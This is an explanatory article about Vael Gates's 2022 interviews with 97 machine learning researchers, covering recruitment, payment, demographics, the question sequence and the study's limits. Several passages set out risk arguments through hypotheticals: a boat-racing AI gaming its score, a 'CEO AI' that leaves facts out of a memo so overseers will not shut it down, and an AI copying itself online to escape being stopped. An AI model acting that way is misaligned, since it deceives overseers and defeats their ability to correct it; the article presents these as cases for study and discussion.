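# Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with machine learning researchers: recruitment, sample and questions

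## What were these interviews, and why were they done?

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 artificial intelligence researchers about the future of AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place over Zoom. Gates (who uses the pronoun "they") asked what the researchers hoped for and feared from the technology, and when, if ever, they expected machines to match people in all areas. Gates then presented two arguments that such machines could be dangerous. Almost all the researchers had recent papers at a major machine learning conference. Most had never heard of AI alignment, the research field that has grown up around those two arguments.

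At the time of the interviews, the researchers had seen GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but ChatGPT was still about nine months away. Gates (2022), in the talk *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, pointed out that most of the interviews also predated the models released that April and May. These included PaLM, a much larger language model, and Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Researchers who told Gates that human-level AI was a distant prospect were therefore judging from earlier systems.

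### From an ethnography to an interview study

Gates finished a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, specializing in computational cognitive science, which builds mathematical models of how people think. They modelled how people collaborate, according to Stanford FSI's biography *Vael Gates*, and also did some research with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that works on AI safety. They then held their Stanford fellowship at two centres, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC).

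In June 2021 Gates was planning an ethnography of AI researchers. Ethnographers usually spend a long time among a group of people to learn how they see their world. Gates wanted to know how AI researchers understood the risks of AI, which technical directions they were taking and what the field's social environment was like. According to Stanford HAI's profile *Vael Gates* (2021), the scope was still open, and Gates was inviting feedback and potential interviewees.

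By September, Gates was more explicit about the motive. In *Seeking social science students / collaborators interested in AI existential risks* (2021), they described themselves as a social scientist who hoped to help reduce long-term risks from AI. The post listed research topics for students, including how people perceive long-term AI safety, what incentives lead researchers to choose one area over another, and how to get more people involved. The interviews would touch on all of these. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023), Gates credits the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch with suggesting the interview project.

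Gates's study ended up much less detailed than an ethnography, since an hour on Zoom gives no view of a laboratory at work. But the short calls allowed one person to interview many people. Gates held 86 of the interviews between 2 February and 4 March, or nearly three a day, including weekends.

Surveys could reach even more people, and researchers had already run some. In the Stanford talk, Gates cited a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outdo human workers would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. But that figure doesn't show why a person chose it, or how they would reply to somebody who thought it too low. Gates wanted the reasons, and so chose semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but may reorder them, reword them, skip some or follow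 up an interesting answer. The drawback is that two people have not always answered quite the same question. Gates said they were after "an exploration of opinions and arguments", and described a typical interview as questions and answers that often turned into a healthy back-and-forth.

### The ideas under discussion

Much of the conversation was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Gates gave the Stanford audience Wikipedia's definition, the hypothetical ability of an agent to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can, but defined the term more loosely with the researchers. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), which replaces the researcher's name with a code, Gates describes a system whose cognitive capacities could replace all current jobs, and gives "a CEO AI or a scientist AI" as examples.

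This standard differs from the 2016 survey's, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI that could do a chief executive's thinking might still be very expensive to run or unable to do plumbing. So an interviewee's date for AGI and a survey respondent's date for "high-level machine intelligence" are estimates of different events. Gates conceded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023) that the interviews had defined AGI imprecisely.

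The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, rather than just what they managed to specify. Gates's favourite illustration in the talk was a boat-racing video game called Coast Runners. The designers wanted an AI to learn to win races, but they trained it to maximize its score. The AI found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing, and it drove in circles collecting them instead of racing.

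In a game, this is funny and easy to fix. Gates argued that fixing it gets harder as systems become more general and act in the real world, because designers would then have to write down what people value in a form that a machine can optimize. People have never managed to write down their values completely, they disagree about them, and they change their minds over the centuries.

Instrumental incentives could make it hard to correct a system that has the wrong goal by switching it off and trying again. These are the reasons a goal-directed system would have to avoid shutdown or limits because they obstruct its goal, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal,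 and Gates took three from him: self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement.

The two ideas make a stronger case together, because the danger comes from a system that is both misaligned and resistant to correction. A misaligned system is only a nuisance if it lets people correct it, and resistance to correction is harmless if the system already has the right goals. Gates concluded that humanity might get only one attempt at aligning a sufficiently capable AI. The AI would not need to be malicious to harm people, and Gates compared humans to ants, which people step on without hating them.

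A listener can reject the argument at several points. It requires an AI that plans ahead, understands it can be switched off, and pursues its goal single-mindedly enough for this to matter. Gates granted that no AI system of the time behaved this way, and thought the systems were not yet good enough at reasoning to do so. The interviews largely tested where working researchers would reject the argument, and why.

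### Two sets of interviews

The 97 interviews fall into two sets, which Gates ran under different rules.

The larger set is the academic study, with 86 interviews. Gates carried it out under an institutional review board (IRB), the committee at an American university that checks research on human beings for informed consent, risks to participants and protection of their privacy. All 86 participants had papers at the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two of the largest annual meetings in the field. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, so the author lists of these two are a fairly good directory of active researchers.

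Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, describes the other 11, the open-transcript interviews, as separate from any university project. Their participants agreed beforehand that Gates could publish anonymized transcripts. At least one interview, with "cvgig", took place on 24 March, almost three weeks after the academic study ended. Six of the 11 researchers were conference authors, like those in the other interviews. Gates picked the other five, generally senior people at specific organizations, because they seemed "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety".

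| | Conference authors | Chosen experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic study | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Open-transcript interviews | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| All interviews | 92 | 5 | 97 |

The bottom row matters most because most published figures pool all the interviewees. The project's page, *Interviews*, gives the same split of 92 and 5. Other descriptions are less precise. In the 2023 retrospective, Gates uses shorthand and describes all 97 as having written conference papers. The abstract for the Stanford talk, in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), mentions "over 70 interviews", but the talk covers 86.

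These five people have little effect on percentages calculated from all 97 interviews, but they account for nearly half of the 11 transcripts released first. One early reader of those transcripts concluded that many AI researchers knew the risk arguments well and held nuanced views on them. Gates replied that the five had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", as one would expect from how they were chosen, while most of the conference authors had not heard of it.

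### Research and outreach at once

Gates wanted to find out what AI researchers think about these arguments, and also wanted more of them to take the arguments seriously. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (July 2022), Gates classed the interviews as meta-research, meaning research about the people in a field and how they work, and added that the project "also had a community-building component". The value of the interviews lay partly in what Gates learned and partly in taking each researcher through the arguments.

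That same month Gates launched the AI Safety Field Building Hub, a small organization to bring people into AI safety. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) lists the 97 conversations under outreach. Gates's reasoning for the outreach was that alignment research lacked talented people with doctorates or more, and that researchers at that stage are less willing than college students to change direction unless jobs, prestige and like-minded colleagues are waiting for them. Gates therefore thought the whole field would have to view alignment more favorably before many of them would move. Gates also hoped to test whether other people could be trained to hold the same kind of conversation.

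Both statements date from after the interviews, when it is easy to read extra purpose into a project. But the September 2021 post already includes the aim of reducing AI risk, and the personal notes Gates published with the first transcripts in May 2022 are mostly about how to change a researcher's mind.

Gates wrote those notes for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts advanced AI among the gravest dangers. Gates worried that younger effective altruists pictured AI researchers as "young, influenceable proto-EAs". They warned that people value different things, so an argument that persuades an effective altruist may not persuade someone else. Established researchers also have worked-out views of the world, and fitting a new idea into those views takes a real exchange. Gates compared the interviewer's job to therapy, where the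 relationship between two people affects how open they are, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates thought it had helped that they came across as friendly, knew the AI arguments reasonably well and could mention a Stanford post.

Most of this is useful technique for somebody trying to persuade, but a pollster would regard it as contaminating the answers. Gates was polling and persuading in the same hour, and how that affected the answers is a serious question for anyone who wants to use them.

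Gates also used the finished analysis to guide outreach, and in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* searched it for signs of which researchers would respond well to a conversation about alignment. Thinking that AGI will happen at all looked close to a precondition for worrying about it, so anyone doing outreach should consider timelines. Researchers wanted concrete problems near their existing work, not just general philosophy. Gates planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision, despite calling the comparisons between subfields "chaotic" and telling readers not to trust them.

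The research was a real aim, though. The earliest recorded purpose, in the 2021 ethnography plan, was to understand the field. Gates also said that the interviews had taught them a lot about gaps in their own understanding of the arguments, and they published many pages of researchers disagreeing with Gates.

### Who did the work, and what came out when

Gates conducted all the interviews. Mary Collier Wilks advised, and Tobias Gerstenberg, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, was the faculty mentor. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang tagged the transcripts. A tag is a short label on a passage, such as "health" where a researcher names better medicine as a benefit of AI. Tags make it possible to count similar answers across many free-flowing conversations. Maheen Shermohammed then did the quantitative analysis.

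The results came out in three stages. On 9 May 2022 Gates posted the 11 open transcripts and an approximate script, mainly to show people planning similar projects what such conversations were like. On 1 June they gave the Stanford talk, which included findings from the academic study that were provisional because the tagging was still going on. The full analysis followed on 2 February 2023, together with a website. The launch announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023), credits Lukas Trötzmüller with an interactive walkthrough that presents the researchers' common views and counterarguments to them. The site continued the project's outreach, since the team wanted it to be useful to forward to technical AI researchers.

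The website also brought a change of policy, since Gates had written in May 2022 that the academic study's transcripts would stay private. By February 2023, 72 of the study's 86 participants had agreed to anonymized release, which brought the public total to 83 of 97. Two researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, later let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022) is dated 2 February, the day the academic study began.

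Much of this later work took place under the Field Building Hub, which had started with money from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and Gates closed the Hub three months later. Gates's next organization, Arkose, was a nonprofit for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, according to FAR.AI's staff page *Vael Gates*.

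## How were the researchers found, invited and paid, and who took part?

Gates took most of the names from the author lists of two conferences, sent cold emails, and paid the researchers who agreed to be interviewed. Very few people replied. The participants were young, mostly male and mostly academics, and more than half worked in the United States.

### Names from two conferences

Most papers at NeurIPS and ICML have several authors, and the first is often a doctoral student. A list of their authors therefore tends to contain more students than lab heads.

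Descriptions of the list differ on whether it covered researchers who had papers accepted at the 2021 conferences or researchers who submitted papers, which would be a much larger group because both conferences reject roughly three-quarters of submissions. Gates (2022) used both words in the Stanford talk, "accepted" when describing the method and "submitted" when answering an audience question. "Accepted" is very probably right, because Gates also used it in the post that released the first transcripts, and the names on rejected papers are mostly not public. "Submitted" isn't wrong either, since every accepted paper was first submitted.

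It is harder to tell whether Gates chose the names at random. The project's page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 conference authors as "randomly selected", but the team's statistical analysis calls them only "selected", and in the talk Gates mentioned only emailing people with papers at the conferences. None of these accounts explains how Gates drew the names. A computer picking from a numbered list would give every author a known chance of an invitation, while a person picking by hand might favor familiar universities or easily found email addresses. Gates later ran a small pilot study of reading materials, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which also used "randomly selected" conference authors. Random selection may have been Gates's normal practice, though the description of the pilot gives no procedure either.

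The word "random" can describe only the people Gates wrote to, because most of them did not take part and those who did were self-selected.

*Interviews* describes the five chosen experts as "outside recommendations", which suggests that other people proposed at least some of the names, but Gates sent cold emails to them too.

### The invitation

Gates told a reader that the emails followed a standard academic formula: "I am conducting a survey on X, $Y for Z time". Gates introduced themselves as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford studying how "productive and active AI researchers" saw AI and the future of the field. In brackets, Gates explained that "productive and active" referred to submissions to major conferences, so recipients could see why they had received the email.

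Two sample questions followed. One was "What do you think are the largest benefits and risks of AI?", and Gates did open the interviews with it. The other was which attitudes or beliefs recipients would want their colleagues to have, if they could change how those colleagues perceived AI. Fewer than half the interviewees answered that one, because Gates often spent the time on other things.

The email did not mention AI safety. Gates told the Stanford audience that they had left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. An invitation to discuss whether AI might destroy humanity would probably have attracted people already worried about it and a few who wanted to argue, and given researchers with no opinion less reason to reply. The omission seems to have worked at least in part, since most interviewees had never heard of AI alignment and Gates identified only three who were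 already doing alignment research.

Recipients did have some clues to the subject, however. The first sample question included the word "risks", although a machine learning researcher in early 2022 could easily have taken it to mean biased algorithms or surveillance. Gates had also written publicly about AI risk the previous September, so a recipient who searched for Gates's name could have guessed what the interview would be about, though it is impossible to say how many did.

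The omission also meant that people signed up to talk about the future of their field and then heard, usually for the first time, an argument that the field might end in catastrophe. Their answers were first reactions, so they are more useful for learning how researchers respond to the argument than what they would think after considering it for a week.

### How many people said yes

Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference authors was "usually <5%", and added that the figure was off the top of their head. At exactly 5%, Gates would have needed 20 invitations for each interview, or about 1,840 for the 92 conference authors. Lower rates push the total up quickly:

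| Response rate | Invitations needed for 92 interviews |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,840 |
| 4% | 2,300 |
| 3% | about 3,070 |
| 2% | 4,600 |

These totals are inferred from a remembered percentage, because Gates does not appear to have published a count of the invitations. They also assume that everyone who responded was interviewed. If some people replied only to decline, or agreed but never found a time, Gates must have sent more invitations. The totals are at least feasible, because the two conferences together accepted more than 3,000 papers in 2021, most with several authors.

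Gates's rough impression was that the few who agreed to take part were friendly, sociable people who had the time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. That impression came from meeting them, and Gates had no information about the people who didn't reply. Gates also didn't test different versions of the email, so nobody can tell how much the Stanford name, the money or the lack of any mention of safety affected the replies.

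At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed three yes-or-no questions to the 86 participants in the academic study, and 82 answered, some after a reminder. The low response rate to the initial invitations probably had more to do with people ignoring a stranger's email than with any dislike of the subject, which most recipients would not have known about.

### Payment

Gates paid participants in both sets of interviews, and offered more for the 11 open-transcript interviews than for the academic study. Gates expected that the chosen experts would not have talked to them without the money. That is a reasonable guess about busy senior people, but Gates never tested it by inviting them for less. Gates described the higher offer as applying to the whole set, including ordinary conference authors. Permission to publish the transcripts might also have been worth paying for, though Gates did not give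 this as a reason.

Gates did not say how much participants were paid, either in the post that released the transcripts or in the Stanford talk. The closest available figure is a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's long-term prospects, including risks from AI. *April 2023*, the fund's list of its recent grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records $9,900 to Gates in February 2022 for a study of "AI researchers' perceptions of safety". Divided equally among 97 people, the grant would come to about $102 each.

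This can't be taken as the fee, because Bergal and colleagues do not say which interviews the grant covered, or whether it was for participants at all. Some of the money may have gone to transcribing close to a hundred hour-long conversations, and Gates may have had other funds. The grant does show that a funder concerned about AI risk supported Gates's research on the subject in the month the interviews began. Its description of the study also mentions safety, which the invitation did not.

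### Who took part

The figures below cover all 97 interviewees, including the five chosen experts. Where the team lacked data for some interviewees, the number in brackets is how many it had data for.

| Characteristic | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Gender | 87 men, 8 women, 2 other |
| Age, estimated (95) | Median 30, range 19 to 56 |
| Country of work | US 57, Canada 9, UK 7, China 4, other countries 20 |
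| Country of first degree | US 27, China 11, India 11, Canada 6, other countries 42 |
| Position | 38 doctoral students, 8 postdoctoral researchers, 10 assistant professors, 2 associate professors, 3 full professors, 36 others |
| Sector | 66 academia, 21 industry, 7 both, 3 research institutes |
| Years since starting a doctorate (81) | Median 6, range 0 to 29 |
| h-index (86, without one outlier) | Median 8, range 0 to 87 |

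When an audience member at the Stanford talk asked whether the sample was global, Gates said it was not representative of the world but was about what one would expect given who works in the field. Of the 97 researchers, 27 took their first degree in the United States but 57 worked there, so at least 30 of those working there had taken their first degree elsewhere. Eleven had first degrees from China and another 11 from India, but only four were working in China and at most one in India. The sample therefore gives little evidence of what researchers in Asian laboratories thought.

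Gates also told the audience that most of the people they talked to were upper-level graduate students, in their fifth or sixth year. Doctoral students were easily the largest group but not a majority, making up 39% of all interviewees and at most 44% of the 86 in the academic study. The 36 "others" in the table include research scientists, software engineers, five master's students, two undergraduates and 15 people whose job title nobody else in the sample shared, such as a chief executive.

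Still, Gates was right that this was an early-career group. Only five were associate or full professors. Many interviewees wrote code and ran experiments, but few would have decided what a large laboratory worked on.

The h-index measures how much other researchers cite somebody's work. A person has an h-index of 8 if 8 of their papers have at least 8 citations each, but they do not have 9 papers with at least 9. It depends more on a steady output of cited papers than on a single famous one. Because it can only rise with time, a median of 8 fits a group whose typical member had started a doctorate six years earlier. The mean was 14.5 because a few senior people had large scores. The team set aside one further person, whose h-index was over 200 and who did not work mainly in AI. Comparisons across the sample are a little risky, since researchers in some subfields cite more heavily than those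 in others.

Among the 69 academics whose university appeared in the *U.S. News & World Report* computer science ranking, the median rank was 37th and the range was 2nd to 276th. Half of the 28 people with an industry job worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees.

### Where the figures came from

Gates took the demographic information from Google Scholar, personal websites and LinkedIn. This saved interview time, but several of the figures are only proxies.

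The team estimated each person's age by counting the years since their first degree and adding 22, on the assumption that everyone graduates at 22. The estimate will be too low for anyone who did military service or worked before university, and too high for anyone who graduated early. The youngest estimated age, 19, presumably belongs to an undergraduate three years from graduating. The errors are probably small for most people, so the median of 30 should be about right, but the estimates are not reliable as exact ages for individuals.

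The team also used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for their country of origin. This misclassifies anyone who went abroad for that degree, and probably makes the sample look more American by origin than it was. The team measured experience as years since starting a doctorate, which leaves out people who never started one, however long they had worked in industry.

Research area was the hardest characteristic to classify. Gates asked each interviewee what they worked on, and the team separately assigned labels based on people's websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two sets of labels did not match closely. For example, somebody who applies neural networks to medical scans might describe the work as medicine in conversation but list computer vision on a profile. A person could also have several labels. In the set based on websites and profiles, deep learning was the largest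 area, with about 25 people. Computer vision, applications and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error with rewards) had around 19 each. About 17 people had a broad safety label that covered privacy, fairness and robustness as well as alignment.

The team preferred the profile labels, partly because the person assigning them had more experience by then. It also tested both sets of labels by comparing how often each subfield rejected two related arguments, the alignment argument and the instrumental incentives argument. If the labels pick out real groups, subfields that tend to reject one argument should also tend to reject the other. The correlation between the two rejection rates was 0.55 with the profile labels and 0.43 with the interview labels, but each figure rests on only about a dozen subfields, some with fewer than ten people, so the difference could easily be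 chance. The better reason to prefer the profile labels is that people write their profiles in a fairly standard vocabulary, which makes them easier to sort than spoken answers.

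## What were the researchers asked, and in what order?

Gates began with general questions about the researcher's work and the future of AI, then turned to AGI and the two risk arguments. Gates asked only afterward whether the researcher had heard of AI safety or might work on it.

*Interview with cvgig* shows the full sequence of questions. Gates spoke with the researcher, a computational neuroscientist, for 39 minutes on 24 March 2022. Gates had finished the academic study by then, so the interview uses a late version of the questions.

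| Start | Subject | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Field of work | 44 sec |
| 0:44 | Benefits and risks of AI | 1 min 20 sec |
| 2:04 | The world in 50 or more years | 2 min 3 sec |
| 4:07 | Whether and when AGI will come | 18 min 29 sec |
| 22:36 | The alignment argument | 4 min 39 sec |
| 27:15 | The instrumental incentives argument | 3 min 5 sec |
| 30:20 | Whether they had heard of AI safety and AI alignment | 2 min 23 sec |
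| 32:43 | What would lead them to work on it | 3 min 11 sec |
| 35:54 | Whether they had changed their mind, and closing talk | 3 min 5 sec |

The times include Gates's own speaking, which was considerable. Gates gave a prepared speech of a minute or more before each of the three central questions.

### The opening questions

After asking about the researcher's field, Gates asked what excited and worried them most about AI. One researcher, Cvgig, valued AI as a tool for understanding the brain and the physical world, and worried about government surveillance and automated military targeting. Gates did not ask a follow-up question. In the Stanford talk, Gates said they "quickly pivoted" from present-day concerns such as fairness to the core questions, so the transcripts tend to contain little about such concerns.

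Gates then asked what the world would look like in at least 50 years, and told cvgig that the answer did not have to involve AI. Most researchers hadn't thought that far ahead, and many told Gates the question was very difficult. Cvgig expected more powerful technology but much the same society, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war would be more likely than AI to cause any collapse. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month earlier, and Gates noted that some researchers brought up the war.

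These early answers are useful because Gates had not yet raised AGI. A researcher who mentioned losing control of AI at this point did so without prompting from Gates, at least within the conversation.

### Whether and when AGI will come

Gates introduced AGI with a short history they called a "spiel". It began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network whose success at recognizing images set off the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Ten years later there was GPT-3, which could write text and some computer code, translate, and do a little mathematics. Gates asked the researcher to imagine that the money, talent and competition between countries continued, and that algorithms and hardware kept improving. AI might then become general enough to do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, or it might reach a limit that only a new approach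 could overcome.

Gates then asked whether such systems would ever exist, "regardless of how we get there", and if so, when. With that wording, someone who thought deep learning was a dead end could still answer yes.

Cvgig replied that current methods were very unlikely to produce AGI, then asked Gates to repeat the second half of the question. Cvgig said AGI was too far off to estimate well, but would take "50 plus years". At 7:13 Gates asked whether that meant something like a hundred years or a thousand. Cvgig didn't know, hoped it would be sooner than that, and never gave a narrower range. Gates may have influenced the figure of 50 by asking about the world "50-plus years" ahead five minutes earlier.

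The next 15 minutes covered Cvgig's reasons. Gates asked whether people who expected to reach AGI by scaling up current systems were misguided, and what else a general system would need. Cvgig listed agents that have bodies and learn while they perceive, hardware whose circuits behave like neural networks, and above all a better understanding of what trained networks are doing. Gates objected that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting surprising results without that understanding. Cvgig agreed that the results were impressive but remained skeptical, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at the start.

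Other researchers raised objections that Gates had heard before and had replies to. Some thought human biology or creativity was special and machines could never match it. Gates answered that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. When people wanted to discuss consciousness, Gates tried to steer them away from it, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

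With so much discussion, nine of the 97 researchers said at one point that AGI would happen and at another that it wouldn't.

### The CEO AI and its instructions

At 22:36 Gates said they were going to "switch gears" and asked cvgig to suppose that advanced AI already existed. A researcher who had just said AGI would never happen could therefore still judge the alignment argument if they accepted the premise for the sake of discussion.

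In the example, a CEO AI can plan many steps ahead and understands the people around it. Gates tells it to maximize profit while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Nobody knows how to turn an instruction like "don't exploit people" into a mathematical goal that a machine can pursue.

Gates then asked what the researcher thought of two claims, that very intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this failure is dangerous. A person can accept the first claim but doubt the second, since an AI that slightly misunderstands its instructions might do no serious harm. When Gates put the same proposition to the Stanford audience, most people who typed a reply agreed, but one wrote, "I don't think it's dangerous."

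Cvgig "completely" agreed, but partly for a different reason. Cvgig doubted that a society or even a company could ever settle on what the AI's objective should be, and worried about who would control the system. This political problem would remain even if engineers could make an AI follow any objective perfectly. Gates tried to separate it from the technical problem by saying that aligning an AI with just one person might still be hard, even if it often checked in for feedback. Cvgig agreed, and added that people would need to know how the system worked.

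Several researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Gates replied that most people have much less power than a very advanced AI would, and that people share a biology and much of their outlook, whereas an AI's values could be far stranger. People also design the AI, so they have a chance to make its values match theirs.

### The one-page memo

Gates used the same CEO AI for the instrumental incentives argument. As a safety rule, humans must now approve any big plan, and they want a one-page memo. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It has far more information than fits on a page, so it has to leave something out, and it leaves out the facts that would make people stop it.

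The memo makes the argument easier to follow than a story about a robot fighting its owners would. The deception is ordinary, since human employees also leave awkward facts out of memos. The safety rule fails because the people enforcing it depend on the AI for information.

After the story, Gates asked about the argument that very intelligent systems would have a reason to stop people from shutting them off or getting in the way of their goals. As with alignment, the same question included the claim that this is dangerous.

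Cvgig's answer was harder to classify than the one on alignment. Cvgig said that it depended on the objective, and that it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to have a robot chief executive maximize profit instead of people's happiness. But cvgig also thought that simple objectives have harmful consequences in large, complicated systems, and compared the example to Isaac Asimov's stories about the three laws of robotics. Cvgig ended with "I certainly wouldn't do this," which could mean that the argument is wrong because sensible designers would avoid the problem, or that it is right and people should heed it. Gates moved on to the next subject without asking which cvgig meant.

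Gates argued more with other researchers. Some said people could physically stop the AI, and Gates replied that an AI as clever as a human might expect this and copy itself onto the internet first. When it was suggested that designers could avoid telling the AI about shutdown, Gates answered that it would probably work this out. Gates was more sympathetic to researchers who said it is hard to predict how future systems will fail, and agreed that waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away.

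Gates discussed instrumental incentives at length with many of the researchers, but in some interviews the earlier questions left no time for that topic.

### AI safety, alignment research and changes of mind

Gates presented the arguments before asking whether researchers had heard of AI safety and AI alignment. This let the researchers react to the ideas before Gates mentioned that there was a research field on them. A yes meant only that a researcher recognized the term, and Gates said those who had heard of alignment could not necessarily define it.

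Cvgig had heard of AI safety and described it as algorithms or protocols for making sure a system does what it is supposed to do. Alignment was new to cvgig. Gates explained alignment and then, about 31 minutes into the conversation, first mentioned that some people consider advanced AI an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

To work on preventing such risks, cvgig would need to be convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years, or that their own research was contributing to one. Gates did not expect the danger in the next couple of years, and doubted that computational neuroscience was contributing much.

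Gates asked about alignment work in several ways, some much easier to say yes to than others. Gates asked some researchers whether they had taken, or would take, any action in their work to address the risks they saw, and asked others to imagine that they were working on these problems in a year's time and to explain how that had happened. A researcher could describe a plausible route into the field without intending to take it. Gates meant "safety" to refer to risks from advanced AI, but some people took it to include present-day problems and said they were already working on it.

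Finally, Gates asked whether cvgig had changed their mind about anything and what they thought of the interview. Cvgig hadn't changed their mind, and didn't usually expect to in interviews, but had enjoyed the conversation. Gates jokingly asked whether people who said they enjoyed it were lying. Cvgig said it was nice to talk about long-term effects that don't come up in daily work, and that they wouldn't need payment to do it.

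Cvgig then asked what the interview was for. Gates said that they belonged to the AI alignment community but did no technical work in it, and were finding out what researchers thought of the safety arguments. Gates gave this explanation 37 minutes into the interview, after cvgig had answered all the questions.

### Which questions were fixed and which were optional

The number of people with an answer to each question shows which ones Gates treated as essential.

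| Question | People with an answer, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Field of work | 97 |
| Whether and when AGI will come | 96 |
| Risks of AI | 95 |
| The world in 50 or more years | 95 |
| Alignment argument | 95 |
| Heard of AI alignment | 93 |
| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 |
| Benefits of AI | 89 |
| Heard of AI safety | 87 |
| Changed their mind | 58 |
| Working on alignment | 55 |
| Colleagues' beliefs about AI | 41 |
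| Policy | 28 |
| Motivation for their own work | 22 |
| Public and media views of AI | 10 |

Questions with counts of 87 or more were a standard part of the interview, while those with counts of 58 or fewer depended on the date, the time left or how the conversation was going. The two counts for whether people had heard of the terms are a little low, because Gates later reread the transcripts and could assign 96 people a yes or no for each.

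The table can include answers to questions that Gates did not explicitly ask. Gates asked explicitly about changes of mind only in later interviews, but the team also labeled some earlier interviews for this, based on what people had said.

The questions changed as the study went on. Gates used an early version with David Duvenaud on 2 February, the first day of the academic study, and began by announcing four sections. The opening "softball section" covered how Duvenaud had come to his research topic and what motivated him. Gates then asked about his hopes and worries about AI, and what he would like his colleagues, policymakers and the media to believe about it. The last questions were how many hours Duvenaud had spent thinking about these subjects, what he had done about the risks and when he had first heard of AI safety.

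Gates asked Duvenaud when he expected AGI, but introduced this as a "sort of unrelated question" and left out the story about AlexNet and GPT-3. Neither of them mentioned the CEO AI or the memo, and Gates did not ask whether Duvenaud had changed his mind. Duvenaud had already spent hundreds of hours on AI safety research, so Gates may have seen no need to explain the arguments to him. But Gates announced the four sections before Duvenaud had answered any questions, which suggests that the interview plan was different at that stage.

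Gates soon dropped the question about motivation. The questions about colleagues, policy and the public became optional, and Gates asked them mostly in early interviews, when there was time to spare or when people seemed keen to discuss them. Gates did not ask Cvgig any of them. As the study went on, Gates put more emphasis on alignment work, though usually not with people who had rejected the arguments, because it tended to frustrate them.

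### The follow-up email

Gates sent three yes-or-no questions to the academic study's 86 participants on 29 July 2022, about five months after the interviews. Gates asked whether they would allow an anonymized transcript to be published, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work.

| Question | Yes, out of 82 replies | Share |
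|---|---|---|
| Consent to publish an anonymized transcript | 72 | 88% |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% |
| New action at work | 12 | 15% |

These 72 consents and the 11 open-transcript interviews account for the 83 public transcripts that *Interviews* lists. The other 14 people refused or didn't reply. The 72 were interviewed before they knew that Gates would ask to publish the transcripts, so they had less reason than the 11 to speak with an audience in mind.

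Gates was surprised that so many people reported a lasting effect. But Gates could not tell from a yes which belief had changed, or in which direction. Of the 47 people who replied and had accepted the alignment argument during the interview, 21 reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 of the other 35 who replied. Perhaps people who had rejected the argument accepted it later, found it interesting, or became surer that it was wrong. The reading material Gates sent after at least some of the interviews may also have contributed to the effect.

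Researchers who told Gates at the end of their interviews that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later. But 7 of the 19 respondents who had said they hadn't changed their minds also reported one.

The 12 people who reported new actions at work are harder to explain, because none of them had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. Thirteen interviewees had expressed such an interest, and the 11 of them who answered the question about new actions all said no. This may well be chance, since 11 people with the same 15% likelihood of saying yes as everybody else would all say no about one time in six. Gates hadn't asked what the actions were, so a yes could have meant anything from reading a paper to starting a new project.

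## How far can the sample and the questions be trusted?

The sample is too small and self-selected to give precise percentages for the whole field, and some of the published figures depend heavily on how the team counted answers. When the direction of an error is clear, it usually makes the researchers look more receptive to the risk arguments than they were.

### Who agreed to talk

Gates thought the few who replied to the emails were mostly friendly people who had spare time or were interested in the money. Friendly people may be more likely to agree with an interviewer, which would make the arguments look more persuasive than they are. This is only a guess about the direction of the error.

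With so few replies, the error could be large. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point. If only 40% of the people who ignored the email would have called it valid, then at a response rate of 5%, the figure for everyone Gates invited would be 41%. Nothing in the interviews rules this out. Random sampling error is a smaller worry, because a random sample of 95 people would usually land within about 10 percentage points of the true figure.

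The most damaging kind of self-selection would be by interest in AI risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event at Harvard gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard audience was not a sample of AI researchers, and the questions and dates differed, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

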